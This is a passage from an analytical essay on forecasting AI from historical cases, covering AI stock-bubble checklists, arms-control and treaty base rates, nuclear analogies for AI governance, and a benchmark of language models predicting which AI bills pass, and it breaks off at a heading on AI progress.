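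A fall of 49 percent is a bust by most standards, but few novices could have taken part in the early rise. Twelve people owned 56 percent of National Bell, and the other 326 shareholders held about 11 shares each, a holding worth three years of an average worker's pay. The first chapter leaves open, at least at that point, whether to call this volatile stock a bubble. If a checklist gave the telephone a low score because novices were absent, the score would correctly indicate that there was no bubble but would fail to predict the bust, which is all that an investor who lost half of the money would care about.

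### The test on thirty newer technologies

The meaning of the test on thirty later technologies depends on which of these outcomes it used. Goldfarb and Kirsch measure speculation by "frothiness," which compares price movements across technologies and adjusts for how volatile each stock naturally is. Most of the circularity disappears if they checked the scores against frothiness alone, but it remains if they checked them against bubbles as they define them. The publisher's chapter summaries use "bubble" and "market speculation" almost interchangeably, so they don't show which outcome the test used.

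The results are also vague. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from the authors' own school, claims that "in every instance" the four conditions helped separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking. Neither the release nor the book's introduction gives the number of hits and misses. Even if the checklist was right about all thirty cases, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy would start at 89 percent, slightly below the 90 percent that always answering "no bubble" would score if only three of the thirty had one.

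A forecast about AI also needs the number of high-scoring cases that had no bubble. An outsider could try to count them from the appendix that Goldfarb and Kirsch put online in March 2019, since they invite readers to work with the data. They should do this twice, once using bubbles as the outcome and once using price falls alone.

### An 8 for AI

Goldfarb told Brian Merchant, who wrote the WIRED article, that AI had all four factors. So one of the checklist's two creators scored AI himself, in an interview, when talk of an AI bubble was widespread. He may well be right about each factor, but a second person scoring independently would have been a useful check, particularly on novice investors, since that factor would get the same score in 1998 as in 2000, when many more amateurs were in the market.

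Merchant named aviation and broadcast radio as two of AI's closest parallels. Both industries had large stock bubbles. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. But aviation and radio shares both collapsed in the crash of 1929, along with most of the market, so they are closer to one independent case than two.

The score came with no deadline and no threshold for how far prices must fall to count as a bust. This is partly because Goldfarb and Kirsch coded each technology over years of its history, so a high score means that a bubble is likely at some point but doesn't indicate when. On August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape went public, the Nasdaq index closed at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002. Anyone who scored the internet an 8 and sold everything on the day Netscape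 went public would have been right about the bubble but would have sold at a lower level than the bottom of the crash.

Goldfarb told Maryland Today that a bubble bursts when uncertainty is resolved in a way that makes the story untenable. Uncertainty is one of the four factors, so AI's score ought to fall as the bust arrives, and a drop from 8 to 7 might be a better sign of timing than the 8 was. Because 8 is the maximum, the score also could not rise as conditions got worse. Other assessments did change. A February 2026 Fortune headline cited an economist who found only three of four bubble conditions in place, and by late November the finance scholar Owen Lamont, who had previously doubted that there was an AI bubble, put the chance at 70 percent.

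Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 16 percent in 2025, with Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom and Microsoft contributing the most. Chip shares kept climbing until June 2026. The mood had changed by September, when CBS News published *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* By October 19, according to *AI Bubble*, an analysis from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was about 24 percent below its June high, though the S&P 500 was still up for the year. By late November, Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak.

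Someone who trusts the score of 8 can call this the start of the bust, while someone who doubts it can point out that Bell's shares fell just as far in the 1880s and then recovered half of the loss. Without a threshold for what counts as a bust, neither can be proved wrong. Professional analysts had also disagreed at the outset. CEIBS describes two reports published in London on the same day in October 2025. In one, the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall, and in the other, Goldman Sachs International argued that the market was not yet in a bubble.

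### Crashes measured by price alone

The Nobel laureate Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and he thinks nobody has shown that the falls are predictable. In 2013 he challenged other economists to predict the next bubble, as Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* recounts. Greenwood (2018) took up the challenge with Andrei Shleifer and Yang You in the paper *Bubbles for Fama*.

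They found 40 American industries since 1926 whose share prices had more than doubled in two years and beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 industries had one. They then checked whether the findings held for industry sectors in other countries between 1985 and 2014. Because their definition of a crash depends only on prices and sets a size and a deadline, a forecast based on it can be proved wrong.

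On average, though, the 40 industries did about as well as the rest of the market over the next two years, because the ones that didn't crash often kept rising. As an invented example, if 21 industries fell by 45 percent and 19 rose by 70 percent, the average would be a gain of about 10 percent. Fama was therefore mostly right that a steep rise alone is no reason to sell. Greenwood and colleagues could forecast better by also using other information, including how volatile the shares were, how heavily people traded them and how many new shares companies issued.

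Crashes followed 21 of the 40 run-ups, which gives a Wilson interval of 38 to 67 percent for the crash rate. The true uncertainty is greater because several of the run-ups happened at the same time. It's also unclear whether AI belongs in this group. Technology companies now make up so much of the American stock market that they can hardly beat it by 100 percentage points. If an industry is a third of the market and doubles while everything else stays flat, the market rises by 33 percent, and the industry beats it by only 67 points. An analyst could compare the industry with the rest of the market instead, but would then have to recalculate the 21-in-40 figure on the same basis.

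In *The four 'O's that shape a bubble*, the investor Ruchir Sharma (2026) combines a result like this with a checklist of overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. Sharma cites a study in which the chance of a crash passes 50 percent once an industry has beaten the market by a wide enough margin. Sharma also notes that in major bubbles, such as gold in the 1970s and internet shares in the 1990s, prices rose tenfold after inflation over 10 to 15 years, and that American technology shares had recently done the same. This comparison has the same gap as Kedrosky's four forces, because it leaves out assets that rose tenfold and kept their value.

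High valuations are even less useful for timing. When The Economist compared share valuations with later returns, high valuations tended to be followed by poor returns over the next ten years, but there was no correlation between valuations and returns over one year.

### An index of worried articles

The most alarming estimate for AI is a 97 percent chance that it was in a bubble in September 2026. It comes from a study by economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, described in Wilkins (2026), *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The economists used large language models to go through 170 years of *The Economist* and found about 468,000 articles, among some 796,000, that discussed financial markets substantially. The language models scored each of these articles for signs of speculation, and three statistical models turned the scores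 into probabilities. One of the three produced the 97 percent estimate. The figure for the period before the dot-com crash was 94 percent.

The other two models gave about 40 percent, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news summary. That is still far above the historical average, but a reader who sees only "97 percent" misses that the same researchers also got 40 from the same articles. If one period in ten is a bubble, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 6 to reach 40 percent and about 290 to reach 97 percent. The researchers compared the articles with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, which is very few cases for estimating a ratio as large as 290.

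The study found that journalists "cry wolf." According to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the press implied on average a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7 percent of the time. So instead of taking the warnings at face value, the researchers ask whether journalists are more worried than usual. Co-author Marco Grotteria says they are.

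It is unclear how well the index works because two sources describe its 74 percent figure differently. CFi.CN reports that the index picked up 74 percent of bubble periods, which would be good if it seldom gave false alarms. Techkoll gives the 74 percent as a share of comparisons. If the comparisons are between bubble periods and other periods, the figure is a c-statistic of 0.74, about as good as the Fearon–Laitin civil war model on its own data. CFi.CN also reports that the index cut the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11 percent. A typical error of 20 percentage points, for example, would fall to about 18.

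Using a language model could have introduced hindsight in a new way, because its training data contain thousands of accounts of the dot-com crash. The researchers could test for this by removing the names and numbers from articles and asking the model to date them. If it can tell an article written in 1999 from one written in 1989, its scores may also reflect what happened afterward.

The 97 percent is also the chance of being in a bubble, not the chance of a crash soon. Grotteria and Othen (2026) went from one to the other in their headline, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, and told business leaders to prepare. The September reading came three months after chip shares peaked in June, and journalists write more about bubbles when prices start to slip. The index would deserve much more credit if it had stood at 97 percent in May.

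The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment blog, draws the opposite lesson from public worry. It summarizes research on more than 5,000 stock market crashes and argues that widespread warnings are reassuring, because crashes tend to come when few people expect them. American searches for "AI bubble" rose 950 percent in a year to a peak in early November 2025, then dropped off by mid-January. By the blog's reasoning, November was the safer time, and chip shares did keep rising until June. Both views could be partly right, since one is about how long a boom has left and the other about whether it is a bubble at all. But a forecaster can't use them together without deciding in advance whether more warnings should raise or lower the forecast.

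### How many booms end badly

Gildea's base rate of three busts in every four buildout booms has some support from elsewhere. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, in which 37 (73 percent) led to bubbles. Both studies presumably include many of the same famous technologies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

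The investor Jeremy Grantham has a much larger set of cases. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. In more than 300 such bubbles, Grantham's firm found only a few "genuine paradigm shifts," such as oil after 1970, in which the higher price lasted. This suggests that nearly every bubble bursts, but the result may again depend partly on the definition. If the firm fits the trend to the whole price history, a price that rises and stays high pulls the trend up, and the rise may no longer count as a bubble. The few exceptions would then be rises so large that they still counted.

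The exercises also differ in what would count as being right about AI:

| Source | Past cases | Outcome | Reading for AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 innovations, then 30 | Boom and bust with novices and stories | 8 out of 8 (October 2025) | None |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40 industries after a steep rise | Fall of at least 40% | Just over 50%, if AI's rise qualifies | Two years |
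| Grotteria and Othen | 22 bubbles in ten countries | Being in a bubble | 97%, or about 40% from two other models (September 2026) | None |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 buildout booms | Bust, with a median fall of 58% within three years of the peak | Two of three traits (November 2026) | None |
| Grantham | More than 300 price bubbles | Return to the long-term trend | The whole US market is in a bubble (January 2026) | "Sooner or later" |

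Only Greenwood and colleagues define a crash by both the size of the fall and a deadline. By their definition, the 24 percent fall in chip shares by October was not a crash, but Nvidia's 48 percent fall would be one if Nvidia were an industry. The median fall in Gildea's busts was 58 percent, and Nvidia would have to lose another fifth of its late-November price to match it.

### The customers AI already has

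Warren and Gildea are the most careful about where AI differs from the past. Unlike British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power companies in the 1970s, the AI industry so far has not built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. That differs from companies such as eToys, the online toy shop whose founder boasted in 2000 of losing money on purpose.

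But the answer depends on which data centers the coder counts. Companies have committed to many more for the next two years, and Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year to cover them. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by 2.7. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143, so the cost of everything built and committed must be about 385. If revenue grew by 40 percent a year, it would reach 280 and cover 73 percent of that cost. A coder who counted only data centers in service would write "no" for building ahead of demand, while one who included the committed ones might write "yes." The companies can also cancel chip orders that haven't arrived, which would lower the cost and make "no" more likely to remain the right answer.

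Some of the revenue is also less reliable than money from ordinary customers. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which needs chips for its data centers, and OpenAI took a stake in Nvidia's rival AMD. Fortune calls these arrangements circular. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* quotes the hedge fund manager Doug Kass, who thinks the industry is "buying its own revenue." If investors' money pays for part of the demand, that part could disappear when the investment does. An analyst could therefore count only revenue from buyers outside the industry.

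### One boom or several

Judging that a price is too high requires an estimate of the right price, and small differences in the assumptions change that estimate a lot. Suppose a company will earn $4 a share next year, its earnings will grow at a steady rate *g* after that, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. A share is then worth 4 ÷ (0.10 − *g*), which is $67 if growth is 4 percent, $100 if it is 6 percent and $200 if it is 8 percent. A price of $100 could therefore be much too high, exactly right or half what it should be. This is why so many checklists use rising prices, stories and inexperienced investors instead of a valuation.

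AI's growth rate could also differ from those in the historical cases. If AI systems came to do a large share of human work within a few years, their makers' revenue could grow faster than that of any company in these samples, and today's spending might turn out to be too low. Goldfarb's four factors don't account for this possibility, because a great story gets the same score whether or not it is true. But shareholders can lose money even if the story is true. The internet did change shopping and advertising, and eToys shares still fell from $86 to nine cents. AI companies could also compete so hard that most of the gains go to their customers.

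Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, object to treating AI as a single case. They divide it into layers, from chips and data centers to the companies that train models and the startups that build applications on them. As of May 2026, they found that the share prices of the largest listed suppliers were well supported. Nvidia, for instance, had just reported record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion. They saw signs of a bubble among private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. Nvidia's shares have since fallen by about half, although its revenue was strong and its layer looked the safest.

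Coding the layers separately would change the checklist's answers. Chipmakers are pure plays that anyone can buy, and it's fairly clear how they make money. Private model developers have far more uncertain profits, but most novices can't buy their shares directly. Neither layer would obviously score the full 8, so AI may get that score only because the coder combines the model developers' uncertainty with the chipmakers' novice investors.

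Separate codes would also need separate outcomes. Chip shares trade daily, so a forecaster can predict that a semiconductor index will fall 40 percent below its peak by a certain date, and anyone can check. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money, and a company in trouble can delay doing so, so a bust among private model developers might not show up in any price for months.

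## Forecasting AI regulation and treaties from past successes

Experts may argue for decades about whether a law or treaty worked, because there is no measure of success comparable to the share prices that usually let people agree on whether a boom went bust. Researchers who advise governments on AI still draw up checklists for laws and treaties from cases such as nuclear arms control, bans on poison gas and blinding lasers, aviation safety, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. They note what the successes had in common, and readers often take those features as a forecast of what will work for AI.

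A single success is weak evidence about which conditions a treaty needs. The Montreal Protocol had three advantages: a few companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It may have needed all three, or one may have been enough.

### Why some weapons bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) examines attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It builds on earlier lists by two legal scholars, Sean Watts (six criteria) and Rebecca Crootof (eight). It counts an attempt as successful if states actually hold back from developing, building, deploying or using a weapon, whether under a treaty or an unspoken understanding.

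Their factors fall under two headings. One is desirability, a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, meaning the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians, or the risk that it will upset the political or military balance. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states that have them keep them because they are so useful. Gas has some military value, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, yet most states have given it up.

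The feasibility of a rule depends on whether it draws a clear line, as "no gas" does, whether states can follow it during a war, whether they can tell if others are following it, and how many countries have to agree. Before the Second World War, for example, states agreed to limit how they used submarines, but the limits were impractical in combat and soon collapsed.

When a case doesn't fit one factor, Scharre and Lamberth can usually explain it with another. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree, and the rules applied in peacetime. The ban on cluster munitions sounds simple, but its definition exempts weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions and meet four other conditions. These explanations are plausible, but with this many factors to choose from, a historian can explain nearly any outcome afterward.

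### Counting the 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists 44 attempts and gives the weapon, the date, the type of rule, the motive, whether the rule was legally binding and how it turned out. It has no columns for military value, ease of verification or the number of countries needed, so nobody can use it to check how often those factors went with success. A reader can still count the results:

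| Result recorded | Before the Cold War | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or mostly so | 7 | 18 |
| Partly successful, or successful until it collapsed | 1 | 5 |
| Failed, short-lived or collapsed | 8 | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 |

Of the 41 attempts with known results, 25 (61 percent) succeeded, or 31 (76 percent) counting partial successes. The clear success rate rose from 44 percent before the Cold War to 72 percent since. Governments may have become better at writing treaties, but the great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, so most of the newer rules have not been tested in the kind of war in which governments broke the older ones.

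The 41 cases also overlap. The Outer Space Treaty counts as two successes, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon. Four treaties that created nuclear-free zones appear in two rows, while five agreements on missile numbers, from SALT I to New START, share one. The success rate therefore depends partly on how the cases are divided into rows.

The table's column for type of rule allows a rough test of Scharre and Lamberth's argument that outright bans do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Twelve of the 17 bans on using a weapon succeeded, and none of the three rules that only regulated use did. If the 12 successes were distributed at random among these 20 rules, all three regulations would fail about 5 percent of the time. The table lists the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a failed ban, but the main text treats limits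 on air power as rules that allowed some uses. Counting the 1907 rule as a regulation gives 12 successes in 16 bans and none in four regulations, and the probability falls to about 1.4 percent. This is still in-sample fit, since Scharre and Lamberth drew the factor from the same cases.

Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on success. In their table, 21 of 34 legally binding rules succeeded, as did four of the seven others. Three of those four were unspoken understandings, such as the American and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs. Historians notice such understandings because both sides held back, so any that one side soon broke might be missing from the table.

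### Technologies that people left alone

Lists of arms-control cases cover only weapons that somebody tried to restrain, so they omit technologies that few people tried to develop. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases, such as human cloning, in which people did not pursue a technology despite seemingly strong reasons to do so.

One clear case of people choosing not to pursue a tempting technology is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. But a list of such cases can't show how often restraint lasts, because a technology drops off the list once somebody pursues it, leaving only the successes. The compiler also has to judge how tempting each technology was, which is hard to do for something nobody built.

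Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan limited gun production for some 250 years. After the Tokugawa government unified the country, it ordered gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607 and put them on salary two years later, whether or not they made guns. It then ordered at most a few hundred guns a year, though Japan had about half a million samurai. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired six- to eight-pound shot, and the country soon rearmed. The limits had lasted while a single government controlled all the gunsmiths and, for most of that time, no foreign navy gave it a reason to rearm. Neither condition holds for AI, which companies in several rival countries are developing.

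### What the factors imply for AI

Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might agree to limit particular uses. "No AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas," and they compare it to a late-nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization." AI is also widely available, so many countries would have to comply. Cheating would be hard to detect because a smart missile can look exactly like a dumb one.

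Inspectors could examine the software, but a government could update it after they left. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a journal version of the argument, cites a more general obstacle identified by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The openness that proves a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Stricter inspections might therefore make a treaty easier to trust but leave states less willing to sign it.

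Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways around the problem. States could limit things that outsiders can see, such as the size of armed drones or how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. They could also control the chips that AI runs on, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment to make them.

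AI's score on the checklist therefore depends on what the treaty would cover. Someone who codes "military AI" would answer no on a clear line, easy verification and a small number of countries, while someone who codes "very large clusters of AI chips" might answer yes on all three. The same ambiguity affected whether AI competition counts as an arms race. Scharre and Lamberth don't give a probability for either case, and they make their conclusions conditional on past experience being a useful guide. Their closest analogy is with the weapons of the industrial age, when the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, with only modest results.

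### How often treaties work

Lists of successes leave out the base rate, which is how often treaties work. The most ambitious attempt to estimate it is a 2022 study led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada. Hoffman and his co-author Mathieu Poirier summarize it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected quantitative studies of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 such studies, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported enough detail for the team to combine their results. These covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

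Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for not complying.

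These results don't give a success rate for treaties, because an average effect near zero could mean that no treaty does anything or that some help and others harm. The evidence is also thin in places, and Poirier and Hoffman allow that some treaties may lack rigorous study. To compare very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its typical chance error. A z-statistic rises with both the size of the effect and the amount of data, and four times as much data roughly doubles it. Trade economists often have yearly records for thousands of pairs of countries, so trade treaties may look better partly because their effects are easier to detect.

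The 61 percent success rate in Scharre and Lamberth's table looks much higher than Hoffman's results for security treaties, but it measures only whether states held back. The studies Hoffman's team collected measure whether states held back more than they would have without the treaty. The table counts the absence of weapons on the moon as a success, for example, though few governments had much reason to put them there. Hoffman's team also included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the bilateral missile treaties, some of the best-known successes of arms control.

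A forecaster has to specify whether they are predicting that an AI treaty will be signed, that it will be kept, or that it will make a difference. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the main AI powers sign a treaty limiting large training runs, a 60 percent chance that they comply if they sign, and a 50 percent chance that they would have exceeded the limit without it. The chance that the treaty makes a difference is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6 percent. Even a perfect checklist for predicting whether treaties hold would supply only the 60 percent estimate.

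The forecaster also has to choose a reference class. An agreement to restrict exports of AI chips could be grouped with security treaties, which as a group have had no measurable effect, or with trade treaties, which have worked. The case for grouping it with trade treaties is weak, because they mostly open markets and each country gains by taking part, while a chip agreement would close markets.

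### A feature of successes or a cause of success

Hoffman's team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than the rest. The researchers had planned this comparison in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which lists enforcement and policy area among the subgroups to analyze. That makes it less likely that they found the pattern by searching for one.

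Poirier and Hoffman also recommend putting enforcement into new treaties, and say that treaties without it are unlikely to be worth the effort outside trade and finance. Here they assume that adding enforcement would make a treaty more effective, which can be false even if effective treaties had enforcement. The invented figures below illustrate this with 100 treaties, half of them among countries that already wanted to cooperate.

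| | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that wanted to cooperate | 32 of 40 worked (80%) | 8 of 10 worked (80%) |
| Reluctant countries | 2 of 10 worked (20%) | 8 of 40 worked (20%) |
| All treaties | 34 of 50 worked (68%) | 16 of 50 worked (32%) |

Treaties with enforcement clauses worked more than twice as often as those without, but the clauses made no difference to whether any of them worked. Willing countries were more likely to accept enforcement. An enforcement clause would still be a useful sign of willingness, at least until diplomats began adding one to every draft. Some reluctant countries might then refuse to sign.

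Sanctions make cheating less attractive, so there is good reason to expect enforcement to have some effect. The researchers claim only that enforcement has the "potential" to improve treaties. Measuring the effect would require comparing treaties with similar members and aims, some with enforcement and some without.

The two lists also disagree about a treaty with inspections but no penalties. Under Scharre and Lamberth's factors, inspections would help, because states comply for fear that rivals will respond in kind. Hoffman's team found no benefit from oversight or transparency alone. Both could be right, because retaliation suits some treaties better than others. If a country secretly builds a banned missile, its rival can build one too, but no government can usefully retaliate against another for mistreating its own children. For AI, the value of inspections without penalties therefore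 depends largely on whether the treaty is meant to restrain a rival or to protect people at home.

Both studies favor small groups of countries. Poirier says that treaties among fewer than about five did better than those with hundreds of signatories. He suggests that small groups may be more committed or may already think alike. If they already think alike, cutting the number of countries in an AI negotiation would not make the remaining ones agree.

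### Lessons from nuclear history

Nuclear weapons are the most popular source of lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. The works cover the early years of the technology, international strategy, institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

Researchers often draw different lessons from the same history. Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, urged colleagues in the late 1930s to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace of AI Impacts concludes that this had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord looks at the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs and leaked secrets to Soviet spies, and warns AI developers not to put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will protect their lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think secrecy can damage deliberation and trust.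 These conclusions could all be true, but a checklist would need to count secrecy as either a plus or a minus.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 raises a similar problem. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on the start of the Cold War, American domestic politics, too much secrecy and worries about sovereignty. In another study in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that does the same. This is sensible advice, but it rests on one failure with at least five possible causes.

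Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology. Software is also easier to copy and hide than uranium, a physical material that inspectors can look for. Companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first bombs, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger of AI. Many of these objections come up in the debate over an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Mauricio Baker replies that verification could be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrated on chips.

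Hatz accepts the differences between AI and nuclear weapons but defends the analogy because it has uses that don't require the two cases to be alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivalry does and doesn't resemble nuclear rivalry, and it offers warnings about what won't work. It also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since serious politicians once considered putting the most powerful weapon in the world under international control.

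Historical cases can usefully supply concepts and widen the debate without anyone making a forecast. But a warning that an IAEA for AI would fail is a forecast, and it needs as much evidence as a prediction that one would succeed. The warning assumes that the IAEA works, where it does, because uranium is easier to find than software. If it instead works mainly because governments depend on its approval for civilian nuclear trade, an AI agency that controlled access to advanced chips might do quite well.

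Hatz's review is also limited in what it can show about the analogy's value, because it left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI. A work concluding that nuclear history has no lessons for AI would probably not be among the 43. Hatz does report two warnings from the reviewed works, that there is only one nuclear age to learn from and that nobody can rerun it under different policies. The closest historical parallel to AI may also change faster than researchers can publish, as attention moves from the scientists of the 1940s to the treaties of later decades.

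Domestic safety rules offer better evidence. Some of the works recommend requiring AI developers to show that a risk is below a set limit, as nuclear operators do, or to report accidents and near misses, as airlines do. Regulators have watched hundreds of reactors and millions of flights under different rules, so researchers can at least compare results before and after a rule changed.

### Case comparison in California

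Governments have begun to use this kind of reasoning too. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts for advice on regulating advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists case comparison among its types of evidence and says the purpose of such comparison is "to predict potential outcomes in new domains."

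Three historical cases offer lessons for regulating AI. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its security remained weak even after a student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers in one day in 1988. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful but spent decades publicly casting doubt on it. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. The lessons are to act early, require companies to disclose what they know, and have outsiders check it.

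Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This makes sense for finding out how policy goes wrong, but cases chosen this way can't show how often regulation matters. Their main cases are missed opportunities that ended badly, and they add three shorter examples of rules that worked (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts). They give much less attention to early rules that did little or held back something useful, and to products that turned out fine with hardly any rules.

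Bommasani and colleagues caution that no two situations are ever entirely parallel, and say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the motives of tobacco companies. They also don't support or oppose any particular bill. Their strongest argument for disclosure is that it would produce evidence regulators currently lack, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be nothing like tobacco.

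### A test on 99 AI bills

AI bills are far more common than treaties, so forecasts about them can be tested sooner. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PolicyCast, built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. In one part, language models predict the outcomes of 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method gets right. A forecaster who always predicted failure would be right on 61 of the 99 bills but would score only 0.50.

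| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| The bill's text and earlier events | 0.89 |

Congress passed only 14 of the 558 AI bills that Le and colleagues identified, or 2.5 percent. A rule based only on where a bill came from predicted passage better than a language model that read the bill and was given this rate. This result is a good argument for starting with the base rate, as in reference-class forecasting.

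Adding earlier events, such as a scandal or a court case that led to the bill, raised the score to 0.89. This is only 0.03 above the jurisdiction rule, a gap of two or three passed bills or about four failed ones, so it could easily be chance. All of the improvement came from the 36 percent of bills with recorded events. In a check of 50 policies, Le and colleagues found that 229 of the events they kept came from analyses published after the bill's date, so hindsight may have influenced which events the analysts mentioned.

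The scores are also a poor measure of how well a method can tell which federal bills will pass. The jurisdiction rule predicts that all of them will fail. Suppose a method correctly classified 89 percent of the bills that passed and 89 percent of those that failed. Out of 558 federal bills, it would flag about 12 of the 14 that passed and about 60 that failed, so only one flagged bill in six would become law.

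The language models may have known some of the answers. A system in which eight simulated agents discussed each bill scored 0.96, but it used models trained after 64 percent of the bills. Le and colleagues add that their records of which models they used and how they selected the bills are incomplete, and they conclude that the results are not a fully controlled test of forecasting. A stated training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model lacks later information. Le and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, whose training data officially end in September 2021, six questions about events from 2023 onward, and four of its answers contained the right term.

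Another part of the test is closer to what checklist makers do. The models predicted whether 153 policies from 2024 or later would help or harm groups such as chipmakers and AI labs. Le and colleagues tried three models with three ways of asking, then repeated all nine combinations with 16 labeled examples from before 2024. The examples raised the score in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detailed descriptions of each group's interests helped less consistently and lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45.

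Past cases with known results therefore seem to help at least a little. But two of the three models had training data up to about the start of 2024, so they may have seen discussion of some of the policies. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the right answers from published expert analyses, so a model that scores well has predicted what experts thought a policy would do. The experts could be wrong about who gains.

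Nobody has yet run the same kind of test on a list of success factors. Le and colleagues audited 1,233 policies and recorded 792 as still pending, so anyone with a checklist for AI laws could make dated forecasts of which will pass and compare their accuracy with that of the jurisdiction rule. Testing whether the laws work would take longer.

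## Forecasting AI progress and adoption from past technologies

People forecasting how fast AI will improve get feedback much sooner than people forecasting whether a treaty will work, because new benchmark scores and prices come out every few months. Many AI forecasts still start from the history of other technologies. Some people expect AI to improve smoothly because most technologies have, or to take decades to change the economy because electricity did. Others expect a sudden leap, like the jump in explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived in 1945.

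### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

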